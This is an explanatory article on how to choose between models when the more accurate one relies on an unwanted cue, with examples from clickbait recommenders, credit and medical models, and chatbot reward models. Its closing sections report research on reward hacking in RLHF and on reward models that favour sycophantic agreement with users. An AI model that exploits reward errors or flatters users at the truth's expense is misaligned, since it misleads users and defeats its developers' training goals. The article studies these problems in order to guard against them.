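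Even a long experiment can be hard to interpret. Hohnhold and colleagues explain that the immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the system, which can hide the slow change in users. They found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they gave both groups the same version for a while after the test ended. Any difference between the groups in this "post-period" must come from what users learned during the test.

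A site worried about clickbait could use the same method. It would give one group of users the suspect recommender for three months, then switch everyone to the other recommender and check whether the first group clicks or visits less than everyone else. Google also tracked the change as it happened. Each day it showed the new version to a different random set of users, who otherwise saw the old version, and compared them with users who had seen the new version throughout. Most of these studies lasted about three months, so even Google had very few to learn from.

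### Proxy metrics

Instead of waiting to measure the outcome that matters, a team can measure a proxy for it. The simplest proxy is the same outcome over a shorter period, such as return visits in the first week instead of the first six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate proxies often do no better. They cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring for ordinary changes, but the figure averages over every kind of change, and two months may be too short for the harm from clickbait to appear.

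Click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of items shown, is a poor proxy for goals such as user retention. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, a 2025 case study of a news recommender, personalised ranking raised the rate by over 14%. Most of the increase came from an 11.7% fall in the number of articles shown to each user, which would raise the rate by about 13% even if clicks stayed the same. The share of clicks that users cancelled did not change, so there was no sign that more readers were disappointed. The researchers warn that clickbait often raises click-through too, and that 34 days may have been too short for users to change their habits.

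A company with many completed long experiments can use them to find better proxies for retention. For each experiment, it calculates the effect on retention and on several short-term measures, then checks which short-term effects predict the long-term one. But if chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, both clicks and retention will look better there even if the tested change did nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences make clicks appear to cause retention. To avoid this, the company can randomly split each experiment's users into two halves, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are independent, so they no longer create a false link.

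A proxy can also stop predicting the goal once people try to raise it directly. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending every user a notification every seven days. The notifications will raise activity on day 7 without making the service any better. Clicks can stop predicting retention in the same way. If past experiments raised clicks by finding articles that people wanted to read, more clicks did mean higher retention. A model that favours misleading headlines can raise clicks without raising retention.

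A site can also survey its users, which suits a small site because a random sample is enough. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though there was no clear public evidence of this. The wording of the question matters, and the models predict answers only weakly. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

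### The surrogate index and how clickbait breaks it

The surrogate index, which Athey and others developed, combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Let Y be the long-term outcome, such as whether a user is still active after six months. Let S be the user's behaviour in the first two weeks, and X what the company knew about the user beforehand. From historical records, the company estimates

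μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average outcome for users with that behaviour and background. It then runs a two-week experiment, calculates μ for every user in both groups, and takes the difference between the two averages as the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two assumptions this requires, besides a properly randomised experiment. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once S and X are known, knowing which recommender a user had adds nothing to the prediction of Y. The other, comparability, is that S and X predict Y in the same way in the historical records as in the experiment.

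Clickbait can break surrogacy because the same number of clicks may mean satisfaction under one recommender and frustration under another. Here is an invented case in which S is only the number of clicks:

| Clicks in two weeks | Share of users, old model | Share of users, clickbait model | Retention, old model | Retention, clickbait model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more | 50% | 60% | 98% | 96% |
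| Fewer than ten | 50% | 40% | 92% | 91% |

Retention under the old model is 95%. The index is calculated from the old model's retention rates. Because the clickbait model has more users in the active group, the index predicts retention of 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 92% = 95.6%. The true figure is 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 91% = 94.0%. The index therefore favors the clickbait model for a gain of 0.6 points, but switching to it would lower retention by 1 point.

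Better short-term measures can partly fix this. Suppose S also includes how long people stay on an article after clicking, which Facebook began to use in 2014. If short reading times capture all the disappointment, two users with the same clicks and reading times will be equally likely to keep using the service, whichever recommender they had. This fails if distrust builds up later, or if the recommender keeps showing clickbait after the two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a service has this second problem, because it keeps affecting users after the measurements stop.

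Historical records can also mislead. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that people with more free time both watch more on a streaming service and are more likely to keep subscribing. An index fitted to such records overestimates how much extra viewing improves retention. In an extreme case, a change raises average viewing but lowers retention, because loyal users watch much more while a few users who were already likely to cancel are put off. Bibaut and colleagues propose learning the relationship from past randomised experiments, in which free time is balanced between the groups. This still assumes that a change in viewing will affect retention in the new experiment as it did in the old ones.

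*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. Its alternative method uses past experiments, rather than individual users, as data points. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55, the method finds the past experiments whose daily effects developed most similarly over the first 20 days and fits a regression to them. Because it predicts the long-term effect directly, it doesn't need the surrogacy assumption.

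But if a clickbait model's first 20 days look like those of a genuine improvement, the method will wrongly match it with genuine improvements and predict a lasting benefit. Hartog and colleagues say that companies can also match on other information about an experiment. The nature of the change would be an obvious choice here, if the company knows that the new model gets its extra clicks from clickbait.

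### What explanations add

A site with 20,000 users has no collection of past experiments, and its own test would be too weak. With 10,000 users in each group, the test could reliably detect only falls in weekly retention of at least about 0.9 percentage points, more than three times the fall that cancels a 5% gain in clicks. Comparing explanations requires no users, so the site can compare two models before either goes live.

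Suppose the explanations for one model often list phrases like "you'll never believe", while those for the other list topics and the reader's past interests. The site can test this difference by rewriting headlines and checking whether each model's predictions change. It can then count how many clickbait articles each model would put in the top positions. This count matters because retention depends on what people see, and a model that doesn't rely on the wording may still recommend just as much clickbait if it ranks articles from the publishers who write it highly.

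The editors can then discuss whether the extra clickbait would drive away more than one additional reader in 400 each week. Their answer will be a judgement, and the evidence from Facebook and YouTube supports the direction of the effect better than its size. If the gain in clicks is only 1%, the site is worse off if it loses more than one additional reader in 2,000 each week, so even a mild suspicion that clickbait drives readers away is a reason to prefer the other model. If the gain is 20%, the limit is one in 100, and the site would need stronger grounds for preferring the other model.

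Large platforms can use explanations for a different purpose, to judge whether a proxy applies to a new experiment. Sigerson and colleagues report that decision-makers often need to know why a surrogate index moved, and that they may adjust an estimate if they know how a new experiment differs from past ones. An explanation showing that a model gains its clicks from headline wording suggests that a proxy based on past improvements may not apply, and that this experiment is one of the few worth running for months.

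There is little direct evidence that explanations improve retention. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence that transparency or explainability affects it, but they were discussing explanations that platforms show to users, such as why a post appeared in a feed, rather than explanations that developers use to choose a recommender. The cases that platforms have published concern changes to ranking, not choosing a recommender by its explanations.

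The site may not have to give up the more accurate classifier, either. It can keep the click predictions and subtract a penalty in the ranking formula:

score = P(click) − λ · P(clickbait).

Facebook's 2016 filter similarly ranked links lower if they came from pages or websites that consistently posted clickbait headlines. The clickbait classifier's explanations are then worth reading too, because a classifier that recognises only stock phrases will miss clickbait that is worded differently. The explanations cannot show how large λ should be, since that depends on how many users clickbait drives away. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed method for finding the ranking weights that maximise retention, because experiments can cover only a few combinations of weights and observational data are biased.

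## Weigh lost accuracy against unwanted reliance

Somebody who knows that the more accurate of two classifiers relies on a bad feature still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid it. Three rules are reasonable in different circumstances:

- Expected value: choose the model that should do best on average over the conditions it is likely to meet.
- Reliance limit: rule out every model that relies on the feature more than a set amount, then choose the most accurate of the rest.
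- Near tie: treat models of almost equal accuracy as equal, then choose the one that relies on the feature least.

These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer has four candidate classifiers, with the illustrative figures below. The spurious score measures how often adding the suspected feature changes the prediction.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on a new source | Spurious score |
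|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 94.0% | 57% | 0.75 |
| M2 | 93.2% | 62% | 0.40 |
| M3 | 91.0% | 70% | 0.08 |
| M4 | 86.0% | 71% | 0.02 |

If 90% of deployment cases resemble the validation data and the rest resemble the new source, M1 has the highest expected accuracy, at 90.3%. A reliance limit of 0.10 selects M3, and a limit of 0.05 selects M4. If the developer treats models within one point of the best validation accuracy as tied, the choice is M2. A developer who picks the rule after seeing the table could justify any of the four, so it is better to settle the rule and its limit or tolerance before seeing the results.

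### Expected value over likely conditions

For the two religion classifiers, let r be the share of deployed documents that resemble the newsgroup posts, and suppose the rest resemble the web pages. The expected accuracies, in percent, are

original: 94.0r + 57.3(1 − r)

cleaned: 88.6r + 69.0(1 − r).

The original classifier leads by 5.4 points on posts and trails by 11.7 on web pages. It therefore wins only when 5.4r > 11.7(1 − r), which means

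r > 11.7 / 17.1 ≈ 68%.

With an even mixture, the cleaned classifier is about three points better. With 90% posts, the original is almost four points better.

The threshold is approximate. If the two classifiers disagree on 40% of web pages, which is a guess, the 11.7-point gap has a margin of error of about three points, so the threshold could lie anywhere from 62% to 73%. A developer can estimate r without labels by reading a random sample of incoming documents. If 80 out of 100 look like newsgroup posts, r is probably between 72% and 88%, which favours the original classifier, but not decisively. Posts from a modern web forum would resemble neither the newsgroup posts nor the web pages, so the developer would have to measure both classifiers' accuracy on them separately.

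Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes often do more harm than others. The table below uses an invented breakdown of each classifier's mistakes. On web pages, the original classifier labels atheism pages "Christianity" in 34.7% of all cases and makes the opposite mistake in 8.0%. The cleaned classifier makes these mistakes in 18.0% and 13.0% of all cases. On newsgroup posts, each classifier's mistakes divide evenly between the two kinds.

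| Cost of mistakes | Original's advantage on posts | Original's disadvantage on web pages | Original wins if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.4 | 11.7 | 68% |
| Calling atheism "Christianity" costs three times as much | 10.8 | 45.1 | 81% |
| Calling Christianity "Atheism" costs three times as much | 10.8 | 1.7 | 14% |

The same two classifiers can therefore have very different thresholds for different users. The threshold also changes if mistakes matter more in one setting. If any mistake on a web page is three times as bad as one on a post, the threshold rises from 68% to 87%.

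Comparing averages can also hide a serious risk. Suppose there is a 70% chance that all the documents will resemble newsgroup posts and a 30% chance that all of them will resemble web pages. The original classifier's expected accuracy is 0.3 points higher, but there is a 30% chance that it will be barely better than guessing. If it turns out to be the wrong choice, it loses 11.7 points of accuracy relative to the cleaned classifier, whereas wrongly choosing the cleaned one loses only 5.4. Somebody who could not replace the classifier quickly might sensibly choose the cleaned one.

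A developer can use expected value to weigh reliance on a spurious feature if they can list the conditions the classifier is likely to face, measure its accuracy in each, and roughly estimate how common each will be. For an undesirable feature, the developer also needs to quantify the harm that the labels leave out, as the retention calculation does for clickbait.

### A limit on reliance

Sometimes there is no agreed way to weigh the harm of relying on a cue against accuracy. A company cannot excuse a hiring model's use of gender by citing two extra points of accuracy, and a developer may have no idea how often a cue will fail at hospitals that haven't bought the model yet. In such cases it makes more sense to set a limit on reliance on the cue and choose the most accurate model within that limit.

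The limit has to allow for noise in the test. In the earlier example, model B had a spurious score of 0.03 for "Posting", but the neutral control word, "Tuesday", switched almost as many predictions. A limit of 0.02 on the raw score would reject model B for behaviour that has almost nothing to do with the suspected word. Subtracting the control word's score leaves about 0.006 for model B and 0.73 for model A, so any sensible limit would separate them.

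Near the boundary, a limit can also sacrifice a lot of accuracy for a small reduction in reliance. In the table of four candidates, lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces validation accuracy by five points and the spurious score by only 0.06. Plotting accuracy against reliance for all the candidates makes these trade-offs visible. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes similar plots for networks that read medical images, with the difference in error rates between groups of patients in place of reliance. The plots show the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The front was often steep, so giving up a little performance brought a large gain in fairness, at least on data from the same source as the training data.

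The front excludes only clearly inferior models. All four candidates in the table lie on it, so the developer still needs a limit or some other rule to choose among them.

### Models that are nearly as accurate

The near-tie rule gives up the least accuracy, and it is useful because near ties are common. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four different views of the same murder. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, define a Rashomon set as the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best ones.

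*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives a formal definition that starts from a reference model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses:

R(ε) = { f in the class : average loss of f ≤ average loss of the reference + ε }.

When the loss is the share of wrong predictions, a reference model with 94% accuracy and an ε of 0.01 give a set containing every model in the class that is at least 93% accurate. A tolerance much smaller than the uncertainty in the accuracy scores makes little sense. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 validation examples, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

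Models in the same set can rely on very different features. Rudin and colleagues compared several models on data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The data included 23 features of people's credit histories and a label for whether each person defaulted on a loan. To measure a model's reliance on a feature, they scrambled that feature and divided the new loss by the old one. A ratio of 1.00 means that scrambling made no difference, and 1.23 means that the loss rose by 23%.

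| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies differ by less than their reported variation across ten test sets, about two points for each model. But revolving credit burden, the most important feature in logistic regression, has no importance in the additive model. A lender who distrusted that feature could choose the additive model without losing accuracy. The lender should still check whether that model relies on features that carry similar information.

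An accurate model cannot always avoid an unwanted feature. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a fixed formula with four independent features and no random error, then used SHAP to explain five kinds of accurate model. The average contribution of credit history length ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 points across the models, against a true value of 31.25. Li presents this as evidence that accurate models can have different explanations. But all five models relied on all four features, and the same two features ranked highest in each. Each feature carried information that the others did not, so a model needed all four to be accurate.

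Rudin and colleagues argue that noisy outcomes make Rashomon sets larger. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample to another, which makes it easier to overfit to accidents of the training data. Analysts respond by using simpler models, and a larger share of these is close to the best. The near-tie rule should therefore lose the least accuracy for outcomes that nobody can predict well, such as reoffending, loan default or return to hospital. Rudin and colleagues write mainly about tabular data, and their argument is weaker for images and text, where one kind of model can be much better than another.

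### Finding the least reliant model

For some simple kinds of model, a program can list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) does this for small decision trees and calculates the lowest and highest reliance on each feature. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, some of the near-best trees relied heavily on features related to prior convictions. One such set, which Rudin and colleagues show in an interactive display, contains 1,365 trees. If a vendor claims that no accurate tree can avoid a certain feature, searching the full list will confirm or refute the claim for that class of trees and that tolerance.

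If the list of models is too long to check in full, a sample may be enough. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) reports that sample estimates of the lowest and highest reliance were consistently close to the true values. A sample can still miss the least reliant model, so the lowest reliance it finds may be higher than the true minimum but never lower.

Developers cannot list every good neural network, so in practice they train many and keep the good ones. *VAR* (2025), an overview with a tool for displaying Rashomon sets, reports that complete lists of good models exist for decision trees and additive models, but only samples for neural networks. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which studies models for understanding street scenes, kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best one's validation performance. All 100 boosted-tree models qualified,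 but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks did. A developer who retrains a network three times may therefore have just one or two usable alternatives.

Near-equality can apply to more than one measure. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a definition with a separate tolerance for each metric, so a developer could require candidates to be close to the best in both overall and worst-group accuracy. However, *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that a Rashomon set need not contain models that make different predictions, although sets from data with many features often do. If every candidate learned the same header line, even the one that relies on it least may still rely on it heavily, as M2 does in the table of four candidates.

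Being close to the best in validation gives little protection against a large change in the data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that models within ε/2 of the best stay within ε of the new best if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new data, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε²/8. By a standard inequality, a shift this small changes the probability of any set of cases by at most ε/4, or 2.5 percentage points when ε = 0.10. "Posting" appears in 22% of the newsgroup training posts and probably in very few web pages, so the shift from Usenet to the web is far too large for the guarantee to apply.

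### Choosing medical models by what they encode

Yang and colleagues tested a version of the near-tie rule on 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The networks covered every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The researchers measured how much each network encoded about an attribute by freezing its internal representations of the images and testing how well a simple classifier trained on them could predict the attribute.

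They also measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of the more harmful mistake. That mistake is missing a disease or, for networks that decide whether an X-ray is normal, calling an ill patient healthy. Ordinary networks for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Networks that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that the paper highlights.

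Choosing the network with the smallest fairness gap in validation worked poorly on X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Overall performance on the Boston images predicted performance on the new ones well, but fairness often did not carry over. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for one combination of task and attribute and −0.50 for another. Of the 16 combinations, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one.

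The researchers therefore kept only networks whose validation AUC was within 5% of the best ordinary network's, and compared eight ways of choosing among them across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. For each combination, they calculated how much the chosen network's gap exceeded the smallest available. Choosing the network that encoded the least about the attribute gave a smaller average excess than choosing the network with the smallest validation gap. The p-value was 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ when they measured encoding by the simple classifier's accuracy, and about 2 × 10⁻¹² when they used its AUC.

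These p-values don't measure how much better the rule is, and Yang and colleagues show the size of the improvement only in a chart. The smaller p-value also overstates the evidence. Two sets of 42 results cannot produce a p-value anywhere near 10⁻⁹⁴, so the test probably compared the 1,000 averages generated by resampling those results. More resampling would make the p-value even smaller without adding any patients or hospitals.

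A network can encode a patient's age without relying on it for the diagnosis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But nobody can easily edit an X-ray to change only the patient's race, so measuring encoding is a practical substitute when testing reliance directly is too difficult.

The fairer networks had lower average precision and F-scores when recognising normal X-rays. They also had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Sometimes a diagnosis should take the attribute into account. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so the model's reliance on it should match the true effect rather than be eliminated.

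Even highly accurate models need these checks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a large chest X-ray model trained on images and text. The model encoded significantly more demographic information than radiologists could infer, and its fairness gaps were consistently larger than theirs.

### Repair the model instead

A developer may be able to repair a candidate before choosing between them. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether people without training in machine learning could repair the original religion classifier. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk each saw ten documents with ten-word LIME explanations and marked the words they thought the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers removed each worker's words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. They showed each of these to five new workers, which gave 50, and repeated the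 step to get 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed.

Accuracy on the web pages improved over the three rounds, and improved more when submodular pick chose the documents than when the researchers chose them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues graph the accuracies but don't give a figure for the gain, and write that the finished classifiers generalise "much better". Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three workers in succession could repair a classifier in just under 11 minutes of work.

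By the end, the workers had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random choice. At least half the workers had selected 174 of the 200, and all of them had selected 68. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that people were converging on similar, correct models. People can also agree on a mistaken idea of which words matter, but the better results on web pages suggest that most deletions were sensible. The experiment had no group that deleted words at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the workers' judgement.

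A related demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues let users click on words to delete them, then retrained the classifier, gave each user a score on hidden examples, and showed the scores on a leader board. This is a pleasant way to teach the method, but choosing a model by its leader board score is risky. If 250 equally good classifiers each scored about 70% on 1,638 pages, the standard error of each score would be about 1.1 points. The top score could then be around three points too high by luck alone, assuming the classifiers' errors were independent. Anyone who picks the top classifier needs a second labelled sample to measure its accuracy.

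Images have no words to delete, but developers can alter the training pictures. *Drop the shortcuts* altered chest X-rays and brain scans to disguise demographic information, with the aim of improving disease detection. Developers can also change the training method. Of the six methods Yang and colleagues compared, one that trains a network to remove demographic information from its internal representation led to the smallest average gaps on outside data.

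A repaired model is a new candidate and needs the same tests as the others. If the repair reduces accuracy only slightly, there may be no need to choose between the original candidates. If neither the candidates nor the repaired model is good enough, the right decision is to deploy none of them. The cleaned religion classifier beats the original on web pages but still misclassifies 31% of them.

### When to keep the more accurate model

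The more accurate model is the right choice if the suspected feature is valid, like the frequent hospital visits of dialysis patients, or if a direct test shows that the other model relies on it just as much. It is also the right choice if the deployment data will clearly resemble the validation data and using the feature causes no harm that the labels don't reflect. For example, an archive sorting more posts from the same newsgroups and years should use the original religion classifier, even though it relies on header lines.

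A temporary advantage can be worth taking if mistakes do little harm and the developer can replace the model quickly. Suppose the original classifier works on newsgroup posts until the documents suddenly change to web pages, and the developer needs four weeks to notice and switch to the cleaned one. Over those weeks, the original classifier falls behind by 11.7 points of accuracy a week, or about 47 in total. Its earlier lead of 5.4 points a week makes up for that loss if the change comes after nine weeks or more. The calculation assumes that somebody checks labelled examples regularly, and it is no help when a single mistake does irreversible harm.

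A vague suspicion is a poor reason to give up a large lead in accuracy. If reviewers dislike a feature, but tests show that the more accurate model relies on it little and nobody can say how the feature would fail or whom it would hurt, the developer should keep that model and continue to watch the feature.

### What to record

A written record lets other people check the decision and makes it harder to change the rule afterwards to suit a favourite model. For the religion classifiers, it might look like this:

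| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates and accuracy in each condition | Original: 94.0% on posts, 57.3% on web pages. Cleaned: 88.6% and 69.0% |
| Suspected feature and test results | "Posting", with the number of switched predictions for each model and for a neutral word |
| Who judged the feature, and why | An editor who knows that web pages have no Usenet headers |
| Rule, chosen before the tests | Highest expected accuracy |
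| Assumptions | Half the documents resemble web pages, and all mistakes cost the same |
| Choice and its price | Cleaned, which gives up 5.4 points on newsgroup posts |
| When to reconsider | Newsgroup posts exceed 68% of incoming documents |

The record should include rejected candidates and attempted repairs, since a later reader may otherwise assume that nobody tried them. It should also say who will monitor the model and how often. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment. They recommended continuously monitoring performance, both overall and for each patient group.

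One of their networks shows why the overall figure is not enough. It was trained on a Californian collection to recognise normal X-rays, and there it misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

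## Apply the same checks to reward models and chatbots

Chatbot developers face a similar choice when they pick a reward model. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and developers then use its scores to train a chatbot. An unwanted cue can do more damage here than in a spam filter, because the chatbot learns to put the cue into its answers, while the filter only misjudges messages that already contain it.

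### What a reward model's accuracy measures

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard design. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. For two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 73%, and if their scores are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5.

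Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to a question and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure such as PPO changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from changing too much from its starting version.

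### When the more accurate reward model trains a worse chatbot

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions. They used reward models that they had trained for different lengths of time, with accuracies from 44% to 77%. Moderately accurate reward models led to the best answers on relevance, factuality and completeness. But the researchers measured all three with other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate, about a point better than the best ones under test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, higher scores went with worse chatbots after training.

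Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proposed that a chatbot learns quickly only if the reward model gives clearly different scores to answers the chatbot already tends to write. They measured the spread in scores by the reward variance.

Suppose a chatbot gives one of two answers, each half the time. One reward model scores the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.1, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the variances are 0.16 and 0.0001. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the chatbot by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

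(reward variance)^(−1/3).

All else being equal, this minimum is about 12 times longer for the second reward model. Scaling up a reward model's scores also raises their variance, so both models' scores need to be on the same scale for a fair comparison. Even then, a model can have a low variance if its scores differ mainly between answers that the chatbot rarely writes.

To test this, the researchers let an existing reward model, ArmoRM, stand in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on its rankings, using different shares of pairs written by the chatbot itself. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but squeezed the scores together. Three of the models they compared were:

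| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the chatbot's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the chatbot more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the chatbot, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

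Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training, because a chatbot eventually starts to exploit the errors of an imperfect reward model. This is called reward hacking, and the chatbot's true quality can then fall while its scores keep rising. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every chatbot. The scores it gave rose the most, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one chatbot was not always the best for another. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, only the ranking of responses matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

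The results from RewardBench 2 fit this account. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores about 25%. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, and benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train chatbots by PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good chatbots, as long as they came from the same model family as the chatbot and had learned from similar prompts. When either condition failed, results were much worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the top-scoring model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

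More recent work has improved the measurements but hasn't solved the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally harmful, though some errors do no harm in training or even help. Its adjusted versions of accuracy usually predict the finished chatbot's performance better, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match both best-of-N and PPO results much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

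### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

*BiasReducer* (2026) lists attributes that reward models may favour, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth. It notes that the importance of these attributes varies between datasets.

Length and agreement need different judgements. A longer answer often contains more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) accepts that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate. Agreement is closer to clickbait, because people may really prefer an answer that confirms their opinion. A reward model that favours agreement can therefore be accurate on new pairs of answers too. The harm occurs later, when somebody acts on the bad advice.

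The simplest check for length bias is to plot scores against answer length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) did this for mathematics and found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers. But longer solutions may also contain more mistakes, and a plot cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. Editing answers separates the two better. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-4o add a cue, such as redundant elaboration or prestigious-sounding language, to the rejected answer in a pair while keeping its meaning and quality. The researchers used the edited pairs to retrain reward models, but such pairs can also be used to test them.

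Suppose two reward models are equally accurate. A developer takes pairs that both rank correctly, edits the rejected answers, and counts how often the edited answer overtakes the preferred one. With invented results:

| Edit to the rejected answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewording, as a control | 3% | 3% |
| Padding that adds no information | 21% | 5% |
| Bullet points and bold type | 12% | 11% |
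| An opening that agrees with the user | 4% | 16% |

Model A is probably the better choice for a chatbot that people ask about their health or marriage. It relies on length, which a developer can measure and penalise during training, while Model B relies on agreement with the user, which is harder to detect automatically and more dangerous in such a chatbot. Formatting gives no reason to prefer either model.

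Researchers measure agreement with the user in several ways. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* adds a sycophantic opening to some of the preferred and rejected answers and checks how accuracy changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses prompts in which the user is mistaken. For each prompt, it samples 64 answers that agree with the user and 64 that correct the mistake, then compares their average scores. If the agreeing answers score higher, training will tend to reinforce the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on a significant share of the prompts, at similar rates across several types of reward model.

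Researchers can check a finished chatbot without a reward model. *SWAY* (2026) changes only the opinion the user expresses, such as from confidence in a claim to doubt, and measures whether the chatbot's agreement changes too. Both prompts contain the same facts, so any consistent difference comes from the user's stance. A score of zero means the stance makes no difference.

After a model's reliance on one cue is corrected, its reliance on others needs to be tested again. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias shifts training pressure towards other biases, much as removing one input from the lipstick classifier made it rely more on another.

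### Cues in the benchmark itself

A benchmark can contain the same cues as the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search stage of UNMASK, their program for finding surface patterns that predict a label, on each part of RewardBench 2. In the part called Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the mathematics part, a teacher-like opening predicted the preferred answer. In the part on factual accuracy, Markdown headings helped predict which answer was preferred.

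The strongest association was in the safety part, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, meaning that every answer with this pattern had the same label. This is probably because Malik and colleagues built that part by pairing one refusal with three answers that comply. If so, the test is meant to reward refusing, and the pattern is a legitimate signal, like praise in a positive film review. Still, a reward model that rated every apology highly could score well without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

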